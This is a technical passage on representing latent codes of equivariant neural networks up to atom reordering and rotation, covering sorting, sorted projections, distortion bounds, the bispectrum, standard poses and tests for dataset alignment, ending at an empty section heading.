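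Deep Sets, a popular network design for unordered data, applies a learned function with as many outputs as needed to each atom's features, then sums the results. For instance, the sums of the first nine powers of the entries determine a nine-entry code up to order. But distances between these sums can mislead. The two-atom codes (−0.01, 0.01) and (0, 0) are 0.014 apart. Their sums are equal and their sums of squares differ by 0.0002, so the outputs are about 70 times closer together than the codes. This ratio grows without limit as the first code approaches the second.

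This happens because the powers are smooth. At (0, 0), moving the two entries apart has the same effect on an invariant function whichever entry rises, so a smooth invariant function must have zero slope in that direction. *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and Mixon, 2023) proves a general version for finite groups. If a transformation other than the identity leaves a code unchanged, any invariant map that is differentiable at that code shrinks some distances by arbitrarily large factors. Sorting avoids this because it has a kink wherever two entries are equal.

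### Two or more numbers per atom

Many networks have more than one latent number per atom. A code is then a table with a row for each atom and a column for each channel, and reordering the atoms moves whole rows.

Sorting each channel separately loses track of which values belong to the same atom. Suppose one molecule's atoms have the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another's have (0, 1) and (1, 0). In each molecule, both channels contain a 0 and a 1, so the sorted columns are identical, although the quotient distance between the molecules is √2. For nine atoms with two channels, up to 9! different orbits can share the same pair of sorted columns.

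Sorting whole rows by their first channel keeps each atom's numbers together, but the output can jump when two atoms have nearly equal first entries:

| | Rows sorted by the first channel |
|---|---|
| Molecule A | (0, 0), (0.01, 5) |
| Molecule B | (0, 5), (0.01, 0) |

The quotient distance between A and B is only 0.014, because each atom in A has a counterpart in B that differs by 0.01. The distance between the sorted tables is 7.07.

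With more than one channel, no ordering rule can avoid these jumps. If two atoms' codes sit at opposite ends of a rod in the plane and the rod turns smoothly by 180 degrees, the atoms exchange places but the pair of codes is the same as before. An ordering that never jumped would keep the same atom first throughout the turn, so it would have to give the same pair of codes two different orders. With one channel, two atoms must pass through equal values to exchange places, and at equal values their order makes no difference.

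One-channel sorting is exact, but this is a special case. Swapping two entries of a one-channel code is a reflection, because it reverses one direction and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. With two channels, the same swap reverses two directions, so it is not a reflection. Mixon and Qaddura (2022), in *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering*, prove that an exact copy of the quotient space exists in Euclidean space only if the group is equivalent, for measuring these distances, to a finite group generated by reflections.

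For two atoms with two or more channels, results by Cahill and colleagues imply that any map to Euclidean space must stretch some distances at least √2 times as much as others. Cahill and colleagues also give a map that achieves this limit. Swapping the atoms leaves their average unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference δ. The map therefore keeps the average, suitably scaled, and replaces δ with the matrix δδᵀ/‖δ‖, which is the same for δ and −δ.

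### Optimal matching

We can still compute the quotient distance itself for any number of channels. Trying every atom order soon becomes impractical, but the Hungarian method finds the best matching in time that grows only as the cube of the number of atoms.

Matching gives a distance for each pair of objects, which is all that a nearest-neighbour search, UMAP or many forms of hierarchical clustering need. PCA and k-means need coordinates. Multidimensional scaling can construct coordinates from a table of distances, but the table requires about 84 million matchings for 13,000 test molecules and about 9 billion for the whole of QM9. Cahill and colleagues point out that finding the coordinates then requires eigenvectors of a matrix with one row per object, while the matrix for PCA has only one row per coordinate. The coordinates are also only approximate if points in Euclidean space cannot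 reproduce the quotient distances exactly.

Interpolation can use the matching by moving each atom's code in a straight line to its partner's. But the best matching may not be unique. For example, atoms with codes (0, 0) and (1, 1) can be matched to atoms with codes (0, 1) and (1, 0) in two ways, with equally short paths. One matching gives the midpoint (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), and the other gives (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). The two paths can decode to different molecules.

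Max filtering turns matching into coordinates by comparing every code with a fixed set of templates. Each coordinate is the largest inner product between the code and any reordering of one template. Mixon and Qaddura prove that almost any choice of templates distinguishes all orbits if there are twice as many templates as numbers in the code. For nine atoms with two channels, that means 36 templates, and computing each coordinate requires a matching. *Stable complete coordinates for multisets of points via basic r-symmetric tropical polynomials* (2026) gives explicit templates instead of random ones, with 54 non-constant coordinates in this case.

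### Sorting many projections

A way to obtain coordinates with less computation is to reduce the code to one channel in several ways and sort each result. Each reduction uses a direction a, a vector with one weight per channel. Taking the weighted sum of each atom's channels gives one number per atom, and sorting these numbers gives a list that doesn't depend on atom order. The full output joins the lists from all the directions.

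Sorting the channels separately uses only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which cannot distinguish the two sets of atoms in the earlier example. Adding the direction (1, 1) distinguishes them, because the channel sums are 0 and 2 for the atoms (0, 0) and (1, 1), but 1 and 1 for the atoms (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Dym and colleagues prove that for n atoms with c channels, where c is at least 2,

n(c − 1) + 1

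directions always distinguish all orbits, provided that any c of the directions are linearly independent. Nine atoms with two channels need at most ten. Suppose that two different codes gave the same sorted lists. Remove any atoms they share, then pick an atom x from the first code. For every direction, some atom y in the second code has the same weighted sum as x, so the direction is perpendicular to x − y. At most c − 1 of the directions can be perpendicular to the same nonzero vector, and there are at most n choices of y. The codes can therefore agree on at most n(c − 1) directions, so one more direction must tell them apart.

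*How many sorted projections determine any n points in ℝᵏ?* (Lester and Sørensen, 2026) traces this bound to earlier work, including Rényi's proof for two channels. An earlier guarantee for sorted projections required (c − 1)n! + 1 directions, or 362,881 for the same nine atoms.

For any fixed set of directions, some pair of different atom sets agrees on all of them. Suppose two sets agree on some directions, and let v be a vector perpendicular to a new direction. Adding a copy of the second set, shifted by v, to the first, and a copy of the first set, shifted by v, to the second, gives two larger sets that agree on the old directions and the new one. In the plane, each such step adds one direction and doubles the number of atoms. In the example with atoms at the corners of a square, two-atom sets agree on two directions, so two steps give a pair of eight-atom codes that agree on four. Adding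 the same atom to both gives a pair with nine.

For large sets, the number of directions needed grows much more slowly than n. Lester and Sørensen prove that almost any choice of directions is enough if their number is about a constant times c log n log log n. For 1,000 points in the plane, their simplest formula gives 144 directions, compared with 1,001 from the linear bound. With up to ten channels, the linear bound still requires fewer directions for sets of fewer than roughly 75 to 100 points, such as the molecules in QM9.

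They also show that 2c − 1 directions are never enough to distinguish all sets of three points, and that a list of six directions that Dym and colleagues published for three points in three dimensions fails to do so. Exact calculations show that other lists of six directions succeed.

All these bounds are for a single list of directions that must work for every possible code. An analyst with a finite dataset needs only a list that works for the codes in it, which is easier to find. Lester and Sørensen note that c + 1 suitably random directions determine any one code, up to order, with probability one. Three random directions would therefore distinguish every two-channel code in the dataset, although some outputs might be very close together.

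With ten directions and nine atoms, an 18-number code produces an output of 90 numbers. Dym and colleagues show that almost any linear map from these 90 numbers down to 34 still gives different orbits different outputs.

### How much the distances change

Telling orbits apart is not enough for clustering or nearest neighbours, which also need roughly correct distances. A map s is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants A and B such that, for all codes x and y,

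A d([x], [y]) ≤ ‖s(x) − s(y)‖ ≤ B d([x], [y])

The ratio B/A of the best such constants is the map's distortion, which is 1 if the map preserves all distances up to a common scale. Cahill and colleagues show that the distortion limits the error in later analyses. A point's nearest neighbour among the outputs is at most B/A times as far from it, in quotient distance, as its true nearest neighbour. If k-means finds the best clustering of the outputs, that clustering's total squared distance within clusters, measured in the quotient space, is at most (B/A)² times the lowest possible.

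*Stability of sorting based embeddings* (Balan, Tsoukanis and Wellershoff, 2024) proves that sorted projections are bi-Lipschitz exactly when they distinguish all orbits, even after linear compression. This is not true of neural networks in general. The paper gives a small ReLU network that never maps two inputs to the same output but has no positive lower Lipschitz constant A. *G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* (Balan and Tsoukanis, 2024) proves a similar result, for any finite group, for a family of maps that includes max filters. It also shows that every continuous invariant function of the code is a continuous function of the maps' outputs, so using these outputs does not limit a flexible enough predictor of such functions.

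These theorems guarantee that the constants exist, but not that the distortion is small. Balan and colleagues work out A for two atoms with two channels and three directions 120 degrees apart. In this case A is 1/√2 and B is √1.5, so the distortion, B/A, is √3, or about 1.73. The lowest possible distortion for two atoms is √2, or about 1.41.

For more atoms, the known guarantees are weak. Dym and colleagues show that for n atoms and two channels, 4n² evenly spaced directions keep the distortion below 2n². For nine atoms, that means 324 directions and a limit of 162, so the guarantee would still allow an apparent nearest neighbour to be almost 162 times as far away as the real one. With random directions, the distortion also grows no faster than about n², however many channels there are.

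They also prove that the distortion of sorted projections must grow at least as fast as √n. In their example, n atoms are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and one of them is moved to the centre. The quotient distance between the two arrangements is 1. In any projection, however, at most about half of the entries in the sorted list change, each by an amount of order 1/n, because they shift into neighbouring places. The squared distance between the sorted lists is therefore of order 1/n, and the distance is of order 1/√n.

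Both bounds concern the worst pair of codes, so typical distances may be much more accurate. An analyst can check this by using the Hungarian method to compute exact quotient distances for a random sample of pairs and comparing them with the distances between outputs.

A sorted-projection output is also unsuitable for interpolation, because the midpoint between two outputs may not correspond to any latent code that can be decoded. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the midpoint between the outputs of the two square-corner examples has sorted lists (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1.5), which no pair of atoms produces.

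### Sets of unlimited size

With three or more channels, some distortion is unavoidable, and it grows with the number of atoms. Cahill and colleagues prove that if the number of atoms is unlimited, no bi-Lipschitz map exists from the quotient space to any Hilbert space (a generalisation of Euclidean space that can have infinitely many dimensions). This result applies to learned maps as well as to sorting and max filtering.

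The proof uses expander graphs, which are sparse but so well connected that any mapping of their vertices into a Hilbert space greatly distorts the distances between them. Sets of points in three dimensions can be chosen so that the distances between the sets closely approximate the square roots of the graph distances. Any mapping of these sets into a Hilbert space must therefore cause part of the same distortion, which grows without limit as the graphs get larger.

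A network with one channel does not have this problem. Cahill and colleagues extend exact sorting to infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum, by sorting the positive and negative entries separately and interleaving them. They leave the case of two channels open. Bi-Lipschitz maps exist for any fixed number of atoms and channels, but with three or more channels no single limit on distortion can hold for molecules of every size.

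## Correcting for rotation: invariant features and standard poses

Rotation is harder to correct for than atom order. When each atom has one latent number, sorting the numbers removes the order and nothing else. To correct for rotation, an analyst can compute quantities that stay the same when the input rotates, or rotate every code to a standard pose. The simplest invariant quantities lose information about the object, and standard poses can put the codes of nearly identical objects far apart.

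### Linear invariants

Suppose a linear map A is invariant, so A(gz) = Az for every rotation g. A linear map sends an average of codes to the average of their outputs. Averaging both sides over all rotations therefore gives

Am = Az

where m is the mean of the code over all poses. The output depends only on m, which lies in the fixed subspace, and the remainder z − m has no effect on it. Conversely, any linear function of m is invariant. A latent space therefore has exactly as many independent linear invariants as its fixed subspace has dimensions.

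For a pair of coordinates that rotates with the image, that number is zero, so every invariant linear map sends all such pairs to zero. The same proof works for reorderings of atoms. A code with one number per atom has one linear invariant, the sum of its entries. A table with a number for every pair of atoms has two, the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of the other entries.

### Random invariant projections

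The random map that revealed the digit groups in the two-dimensional plots is a linear invariant. To build one, Hansen and colleagues start from a basis of the invariant linear maps, which earlier work provides for both reorderings and rotations, and add the basis maps with random weights. Each new set of weights gives another output.

A feature map has a vector at every pixel, which gives it many linear invariants even though a single rotating vector has none. When the image rotates, each vector rotates and also moves to a new pixel, so a vector that pointed away from the image's centre still does. The average outward and anticlockwise components of the vectors on a ring of pixels are therefore both invariant. Each rotating channel gives these two linear invariants per ring, and each invariant channel gives one, its average over the ring. A feature map with three rings and 64 channels of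 each kind would have 576 linear invariants, while a single feature vector with the same channels has only the 64 from its invariant channels. On a grid of square pixels, the invariance is exact only for quarter turns.

Random projections are a standard way to reduce dimensionality because, with enough outputs, they roughly preserve distances. Here they can preserve only the distances between mean codes. Two images whose codes have the same mean but different remainders produce identical outputs, however many projections the analyst draws.

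Hansen and colleagues conclude from the digit plot and the nearest-neighbour score that the projections retain a high degree of information. Both show only how well the projections separate the ten digits. The projections may do this well because the classifier's final stages average the features over the image and apply another invariant linear map, so training pushes label information into the fixed subspace. An autoencoder has no such stage, and the same projection could work much less well on its codes.

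The projections cannot be used for interpolation because they discard the remainder. An analyst can recover at most m from an output, and an equivariant decoder turns m into a circular pattern.

### Lengths, angles and mirror images

Nonlinear invariants can use the rotating coordinates too. The simplest are the lengths of the individual vectors, but these ignore the angles between them. Suppose a code consists of two vectors, u and v, that both rotate with the image:

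| u | v | Linear invariants | Lengths | Inner product | Signed area u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | −1 |

The lengths are the same in all three rows because rotation preserves length, even when each vector turns by a different angle. A code of 64 vectors in the plane has 128 coordinates, and removing one shared rotation leaves 127 degrees of freedom. The 64 lengths capture only about half of them.

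The inner product separates the parallel vectors from the perpendicular ones, but not the second row from its mirror image, the third. Yet the quotient distance between these two codes is 2, the largest possible for codes of their length. Winter and colleagues point out that models that use only the distances or angles between points likewise cannot distinguish two Tetris-like shapes that are mirror images of each other. The signed area does distinguish mirror images in the plane, and the signed volume spanned by three vectors does the same in three dimensions.

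For planar vectors that rotate at the same rate, the inner products and signed areas of all pairs determine the code up to rotation. They also lead to useful distances. Write each vector as a complex number zⱼ, with its conjugate z̄ⱼ. The quotient distance between two codes z and w then has a formula that needs no search over angles:

d([z], [w])² = ‖z‖² + ‖w‖² − 2|Σ z̄ⱼwⱼ|

For methods that need coordinates, such as PCA, an analyst can use the table of all products zᵢz̄ⱼ, with each product divided by the length of the code. The real part of each product is an inner product, and the imaginary part is a signed area, up to a choice of sign convention. Direct calculation shows that the distance between two such tables is between 1 and √2 times the quotient distance.

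### The bispectrum

Inner products between features are not invariant if the features rotate at different rates. Let aₙ be a complex feature that rotates by nφ when the image rotates by φ. The rotation multiplies a₁ by e^{iφ} and a₂ by e^{2iφ}, so the angle between them changes. But the product a₁a₁ā₂ stays the same, because its factors of e^{iφ}, e^{iφ} and e^{−2iφ} cancel. This product can also distinguish features that have the same lengths. For example, it equals 1 if a₁ = a₂ = 1, and −1 if a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1.

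The bispectrum is the collection of all such products, aₘaₙāₘ₊ₙ. *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (Lantow and Miolane, 2025) applies it to images by writing each image as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has n waves around the centre and a radial profile numbered k, and its coefficient is aₙ,ₖ. A 28 × 28 image has 185 of these coefficients and 152,025 bispectrum products. The paper proves that 97 of the products are enough to reconstruct the image, except for its orientation and some fine detail.

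The reconstruction finds one coefficient at a time. It first recovers the coefficients with n = 0, which rotation does not change. The angle of a₁,₁ depends on the pose and cannot be recovered, so the method sets it to zero. It then finds each remaining coefficient by dividing one product by coefficients already found. The theorem therefore requires aₙ,₁ to be nonzero for every n below the highest one in use.

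An image that looks the same after a half turn violates this condition, because all its coefficients with odd n are zero. Every selected product that involves a rotating coefficient includes a₁,₁, so these products are all zero and only the circular part of the image can be recovered. A handwritten 0 or 8 can come close to having this symmetry, and small errors in the products could then cause large errors in the reconstruction.

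*The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion (2024)* proves similar results for several finite groups, including all commutative groups and the rotations of a cube. For images on a sphere under three-dimensional rotation, completeness remains a conjecture. In *bispectrum*, Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues (2026) used 380 invariants for such images and recovered all 32 test signals, up to rotation, from those invariants alone.

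They also used MNIST digits projected onto a sphere to measure how much keeping only lengths reduces accuracy. They trained classifiers on unrotated digits and tested them on rotated ones. A classifier that received only the length of each spherical-harmonic component was 77.7% accurate, compared with 95.8% for one that received the 380 invariants. Making the first classifier 48 times larger raised its accuracy only to 80.1%, so the information missing from the lengths probably explains most of the gap.

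A more complete invariant does not always improve results. Mathe and colleagues replaced a network's max pooling, which keeps only the largest response over all rotations, with the bispectrum. This raised accuracy from 73.6% to 78.5% at classifying organs in CT scans but made no significant difference on tissue images. With only 100 training digits, a learned spherical network beat the bispectrum classifier by 13 percentage points.

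Bispectrum values also need rescaling before an analyst computes distances. Doubling a code multiplies each value by eight, so the largest features can dominate the distances. Mathe and colleagues apply a sign-preserving logarithm to the values before passing them to their digit classifier.

### Standard poses

Canonicalisation chooses one member of each orbit as the standard pose and replaces every code in the orbit with it. Sorting is one example. The result is still a latent code, so a decoder can use it, and it keeps all information except the pose.

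For planar vectors, a natural rule is to rotate the code until its first vector, u, points to the right. This rule fails when u is close to zero, because a tiny change in u can then reverse its direction:

| | u | v | u in standard pose | v in standard pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | (−0.01, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Object 2 | (0.01, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) | (1, 0) |

The quotient distance between the two objects is 0.02, but the distance between their standard codes is 2.

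In a plot, such a jump creates an artificial gap. Suppose a dataset contains a gradual series of objects with v = (1, 0) and u moving from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). In standard pose, the codes form two parallel lines 2 apart. An analyst could easily mistake them for two types of object, and k-means with two clusters would separate them. Interpolation also fails, because the midpoint between the two standard codes in the table has v = (0, 0), although v has length 1 in both objects.

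Using v as the reference would remove this gap but create jumps wherever v is close to zero. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that, with enough vectors, every rule has a jump somewhere. For codes made of n vectors in d dimensions, the exact conditions are:

| Group | A continuous rule exists | Every rule has a jump |
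|---|---|---|
| Rotations (d ≥ 2) | n < d | n ≥ d |
| Rotations and reflections | n ≤ d | n > d |

Jumps are therefore unavoidable with two or more vectors in the plane, or three or more in three-dimensional space. If reflections also count as changes of pose, a continuous rule exists for up to two vectors in the plane and three in three-dimensional space. For d vectors in d dimensions, one such rule arranges the vectors as the columns of a matrix X and replaces X with the square root of the inner-product matrix XᵀX.

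### Why the jump is unavoidable

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel use algebraic topology, but a simpler argument works for two vectors in the plane. If a continuous rule existed, every nonzero code would have a pose angle, measured from its standard pose, that varied continuously with the code. Rotating a code through a full circle would trace a loop along which the pose angle winds around once.

Codes with two planar vectors fill a four-dimensional space, where any loop can shrink continuously to a point without touching zero. The number of windings is a whole number, so it cannot change as the loop shrinks. But it must be zero once the loop is a point, which is a contradiction. With only one vector, the loop encircles the origin of a plane and cannot shrink to a point without crossing it, so the argument does not apply.

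*What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner (2026)* gives a related argument for three dimensions. A rule can point the first axis along some direction in the data, but it must then choose a second axis perpendicular to the first. By the hairy ball theorem, no rule can choose the second axis continuously for every direction of the first.

Symmetric objects cause a separate problem. As *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring (2026)* explains, no equivariant rule can assign a rotation angle to an image of a circle. Rotating the image should change the angle, but the image stays the same. The circle still has a standard image, so the problem affects only methods that need the pose itself.

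The theorem concerns the set of all possible codes. In a particular dataset, the reference vector may never come close to zero, and the rule may then cause no visible gap. An analyst can check this by plotting the vector's length.

### Making jumps rarer or smoothing them out

A common way to standardise a three-dimensional shape is to align it to its principal axes, but PCA leaves these axes ambiguous in the ways described earlier. *LexiCan* (Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for molecules. It places the atom furthest from the centre on the vertical axis, then chooses the rotation around that axis by comparing ordered lists of the other atoms' types, distances, angles and heights. It resolves ties by trying every candidate.

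After this procedure, rotated copies of a molecule from QM9 differed by about 10⁻⁶ Å on average. Alignment to principal axes left an average difference of 0.89 Å on molecules whose atoms span all three dimensions. In 64,000 trials on a dataset of symmetric molecules, perturbations of size 10⁻⁸ never caused a jump. Sanchez and colleagues prove that their rule is continuous at almost every arrangement of atoms. But molecules in a dataset differ from each other by far more than 10⁻⁸, so two similar ones can still lie on opposite sides of a jump, for example if a different atom is furthest from the centre in each.

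Dym, Lawrence and Siegel propose using several standard poses at once. In the plane, their method makes one copy of the code for each vector, rotated so that this vector points right. It applies a function q to every copy and takes a weighted average of the outputs. A copy's weight falls to zero as the vector used to align it shrinks and that vector's direction becomes unstable. The average is invariant, and continuous if q is. For n vectors, this takes up to n copies in the plane and n(n − 1) in three dimensions. The weights are needed because in the plane no fixed number of equally weighted poses can guarantee continuity.

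This remedy suits prediction better than plotting. If q returns the code itself, the average can erase it. For example, the code u = (−1, 0), v = (1, 0) has two rotated copies, one with u pointing right and one with v pointing right. Each copy is the negative of the other, so their equally weighted average is zero. A nonlinear q, such as a trained classifier, can avoid this cancellation.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel tested their approach on reorderings instead of rotations. They turned each MNIST digit into 100 unordered points and trained a small network to classify it. Sorting the points from left to right, which is discontinuous, gave 85.6% accuracy. Averaging over 25 orders drawn at random from a continuous weighted scheme gave 88.7%, but using only one gave 74.2%. Continuity therefore improved accuracy only modestly, and the improvement required running the network many times per digit.

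### Separate codes for the object and its pose

A network can also learn a standard pose during training. The model of Winter and colleagues, described earlier, does this. It predicts the pose separately from an invariant code, so an analyst can plot or cluster the code directly.

The pose output must be equivariant, except for symmetries of the object. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its angle is defined only up to quarter turns. For three-dimensional rotations, the network predicts two vectors, adjusts them to be perpendicular with length 1, and uses their cross product as the third axis. This fails if the two vectors are parallel or if either is zero. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel note that their theorem applies to learned rules of this kind, so training cannot make them continuous everywhere.

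The same theorem limits reconstruction. Passing an input through the invariant encoder and then the decoder puts it in a standard pose. If both networks were continuous and reconstruction were perfect, the encoder and decoder together would form a continuous canonicalisation. Where the theorem rules that out, a model with continuous networks must reconstruct some inputs imperfectly.

Winter and colleagues trained their model on upright MNIST digits and tested it on rotated ones. The codes were invariant to machine precision for quarter turns and varied slightly at other angles, because rotating a pixel grid requires interpolation. For three-dimensional shapes from the ShapeNet dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 1,000 invariant codes was 81% accurate, compared with 63% for codes from an ordinary autoencoder. The shapes were rotated only in steps of 90 degrees, where invariance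 on a grid is exact, so the advantage could be smaller for arbitrary rotations.

Marchetti and colleagues use the group itself as the pose part of their latent space. This space can represent the data without loss if the invariant part is large enough to hold the whole quotient space. Their training loss discourages the network from giving different objects the same invariant code by pushing their codes apart.

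### Latent spaces with a chosen shape

The normal distribution used to train an ordinary variational autoencoder is a poor fit for angles, because 1° and 359° should be neighbours. In *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026) instead let the designer choose a shape for each latent coordinate, such as a line, an interval or a circle.

The designer can also build a quotient space for a finite group. The encoder uses ordinary coordinates, but the decoder receives only functions of them that have the same value at equivalent points. For example, if an object looks the same after a half turn, the decoder can receive cos 2θ and sin 2θ instead of the angle θ. Van Hulst and colleagues prove that, for any finite group, there are smooth functions of this kind that also distinguish points that aren't equivalent. They construct these functions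 by averaging simple ones over the group.

One experiment compared two models on images of 6 and 7 at random angles, one with three ordinary coordinates and the other with two ordinary coordinates and a circle. The circle reduced the mismatch between latent distances and distances between the true factors from 0.625 to 0.501, where 0 is a perfect match. Tying some images to known angles reduced it further, to 0.325, so more than half of the total improvement came from this extra information. Reconstruction error barely changed.

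When the data lay on a Möbius strip, even models with the correct topology often discarded one of the two coordinates if they had no known reference points. The designer must also know the topology in advance, and the quotient construction does not yet cover continuous groups such as rotations. In the digit experiment, the model stores the angle as a separate coordinate on the circle instead of removing it.

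### Whether the codes carry the same information

Hansen and colleagues argue that equivariant, quotient and invariant codes can all carry the same information, so they attribute the performance differences that Winter and colleagues observed to implementation choices. The argument is correct for information about the object. An equivariant code determines its orbit, and so does the output of any invariant map that gives every orbit a different value. But an autoencoder also needs the pose, so an invariant code can adequately replace an equivariant one in an autoencoder only if the model stores the pose elsewhere.

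The argument also shows only what an invariant code can contain, and a particular code may contain much less. Random linear projections and vector lengths both lose information about the object, and the results for the digits on the sphere show that this loss can matter a lot.

One model may need a larger code than another to represent the same information. Winter and colleagues trained autoencoders on collections of 20 to 100 digits in random order. To reconstruct a collection perfectly, an ordinary autoencoder needed at least as many latent dimensions as there were digits, because its code had to store their order. The invariant autoencoder predicted the order separately, so its code could be much smaller, and the size it needed did not grow with the number of digits.

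## Aligned data and networks without built-in symmetry

Whether raw codes mislead an analyst depends on the data as well as the network. An equivariant network can give an object many codes, but an analysis includes only the codes for poses that occur in the dataset. If all the objects in the dataset have matching poses, the raw codes can work well until an object appears in a different pose. Networks without built-in symmetry can have the same problem, because they can also give one object different codes in different poses.

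### Atom order in the data

If Hansen and colleagues had not shuffled the atoms of the QM9 molecules, a regular atom order could have hidden the problem. Suppose every file lists carbon before oxygen, so that carbon monoxide always has the code (1, 3) and the second molecule in the clustering example always has (1.5, 3). The ordinary distance between the codes is then 0.5, the same as the quotient distance. The mean of the codes, (1.25, 3), lies outside the fixed subspace, and the codes vary only in the first coordinate, so a plot would separate the molecules correctly.

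If a file from another source then lists oxygen first, carbon monoxide's new code is closer to the other molecule's stored code than to its own, so a nearest-neighbour search returns the wrong molecule.

A fixed convention does not always help this much, because it may list the atoms of two similar molecules in quite different orders. Hansen and colleagues do not plot unshuffled codes, so it is unclear how much QM9's own atom order would have improved the plots.

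An equivariant autoencoder, as explained earlier, has the same reconstruction error in every pose. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proves that each training example also contributes the same gradient in every pose, for any equivariant network and any loss that stays the same when the prediction and the target are transformed together. Gradient descent from the same starting weights therefore produces exactly the same network whether the training data are aligned or shuffled. This means a clear plot and a confusing one can come from identical networks and differ only in the poses of the plotted objects.

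### A test for alignment

Lawrence and colleagues also give a way to check a dataset for alignment. They leave a random half of the data unchanged and apply a random transformation to each example in the other half. They then train a small classifier to tell the two halves apart and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier detected no alignment.

They tested MNIST digits with quarter turns and the other datasets with rotations in three dimensions:

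| Dataset | Contents | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 86.9% |
| QM9 | Small molecules | 98.3% |
| MD17, aspirin | Simulated motion of one molecule | 97.9% |
| MD17, ethanol | Simulated motion of one molecule | 79.8% |
| OC20 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3% |
| OC20, without the surfaces | The same kinds of molecule alone | 96.5% |
| ModelNet40 | Computer models of everyday objects | 93.9% |

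Repeated measurements varied slightly. For example, another run gave 92.5% for ModelNet40. The MD17 scores are for a revised version of that dataset, and each molecule had its own classifier.

The score for MNIST is close to the maximum possible accuracy of 87.5%. Half of the images are transformed by a random rotation of 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and a quarter of these stay upright. So one eighth of all the images count as transformed but look like originals, and even a perfect classifier would get them wrong.

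The alignment often comes from how people prepared the data. The commonly used version of ModelNet40 is already aligned, and OC20's catalyst surfaces lie parallel to a fixed plane. QM9's three-dimensional structures were generated with the program CORINA, which has options for aligning molecules. For MD17, Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the simulations' starting conditions and the molecules' structures.

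The QM9 score concerns rotation, so it does not show whether the atoms are also in a recognisable order. Atom order can be just as regular as orientation. On a dataset of crystals written as text for a language model, a classifier distinguished original from shuffled atom orders with 95% accuracy.

The classifier can score high even when objects have more than one preferred pose. Under continuous rotation, for example, two preferred orientations would be easy to distinguish from random ones. The score can also be low when poses are far from uniform. Lawrence and colleagues built a dataset of points on two interleaved spirals, one higher than the other, and used vertical shifts as the transformations. The data were perfectly aligned, since each point had only one correct height, but the classifier's accuracy was about 50% because it had to identify a point's spiral before it could detect a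 shift.

Alignment can also be weaker in parts of an object than in the whole. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into fragments, each containing an atom and its bonded neighbours, the score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. Similar fragments occur at different angles within aligned molecules. Codes for individual atoms may therefore visibly depend on pose even when a plot of whole molecules looks clear.

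### New poses

A held-out test set usually has the same alignment as the training set, so it cannot show what happens in other poses. Lawrence and colleagues measured this for ordinary networks by rotating the training data, the test data or neither. The table also includes equivariant networks for comparison:

| Task | Original poses throughout | Only test data rotated | Only training data rotated | Equivariant network |
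|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.8% | 40.7% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 78.1% | 16.9% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM9 dipole moment, average error (debye) | 0.275 | 0.471 | 0.245 | 0.131 |

Rotating only the test data made every result much worse. *GC-LIF* (2026) reports similar losses for convolutional networks trained without rotations. Rotating the test images lowered accuracy by 19 to 59 percentage points on five image datasets, with the largest drops on datasets of written characters.

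These experiments measure predictions, but their results also affect how to read plots of the latent space. A network computes its prediction from its hidden activations, so if the prediction changes when an image is rotated, the activations have changed too. A plot of upright digits does not show where their rotated copies would go, so its clusters may be real for upright digits and still disappear when the poses change.

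### When pose is useful information

An invariant map can also remove information the analyst needs, such as the difference between a 9 and an upside-down 6. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated only the test data, accuracy fell sharply for 6 and 9 but less for 0 and 8, which are more symmetric.

Pose also seems to be informative in ModelNet40. Training on rotated objects reduced accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%, although an object's category does not depend on its orientation. Lawrence and colleagues used a small, untrained equivariant network to assign each object an orientation, then trained a second network to predict the category from that orientation alone. The second network was right 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation.

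For QM9, the same test found almost no useful information in the orientation. Errors in predicting three properties rose by only 2% to 5% after the molecules were randomly rotated. This fits the table, where training on rotated molecules improved predictions of the dipole moment even for molecules in their original poses. QM9's alignment therefore looks like a convention that an analyst can safely discard, at least for these properties.

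A molecule's pose can even reveal what a network is supposed to predict. Lawrence and colleagues rotated molecules from a related dataset, QM7b, so that each molecule's dipole moment pointed along the same axis. An ordinary network's average error in predicting the dipole vector fell from 0.100 to 0.037 atomic units, slightly better than the equivariant network's 0.041. The ordinary network could learn the dipole's direction from the alignment instead of the chemistry. Good predictions or clear structure in aligned data can therefore depend on how someone chose to prepare the data.

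Training on rotated data can lower accuracy because learning to handle every pose is a harder task, so a drop does not prove that the pose was informative. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares an ordinary image classifier with an equivariant version on ImageNet-100, a dataset of photographs. Training with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. The equivariant network's accuracy stayed between 88.44% and 88.58% whatever rotations the training used. If orientation had been essential for recognising these photographs, building in the symmetry should have reduced accuracy too.

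If pose might matter, an analyst can record it separately and study it alongside the invariant code. This keeps the difference between a 6 and a 9 without letting pose determine every distance.

### An ordinary network trained on rotated digits

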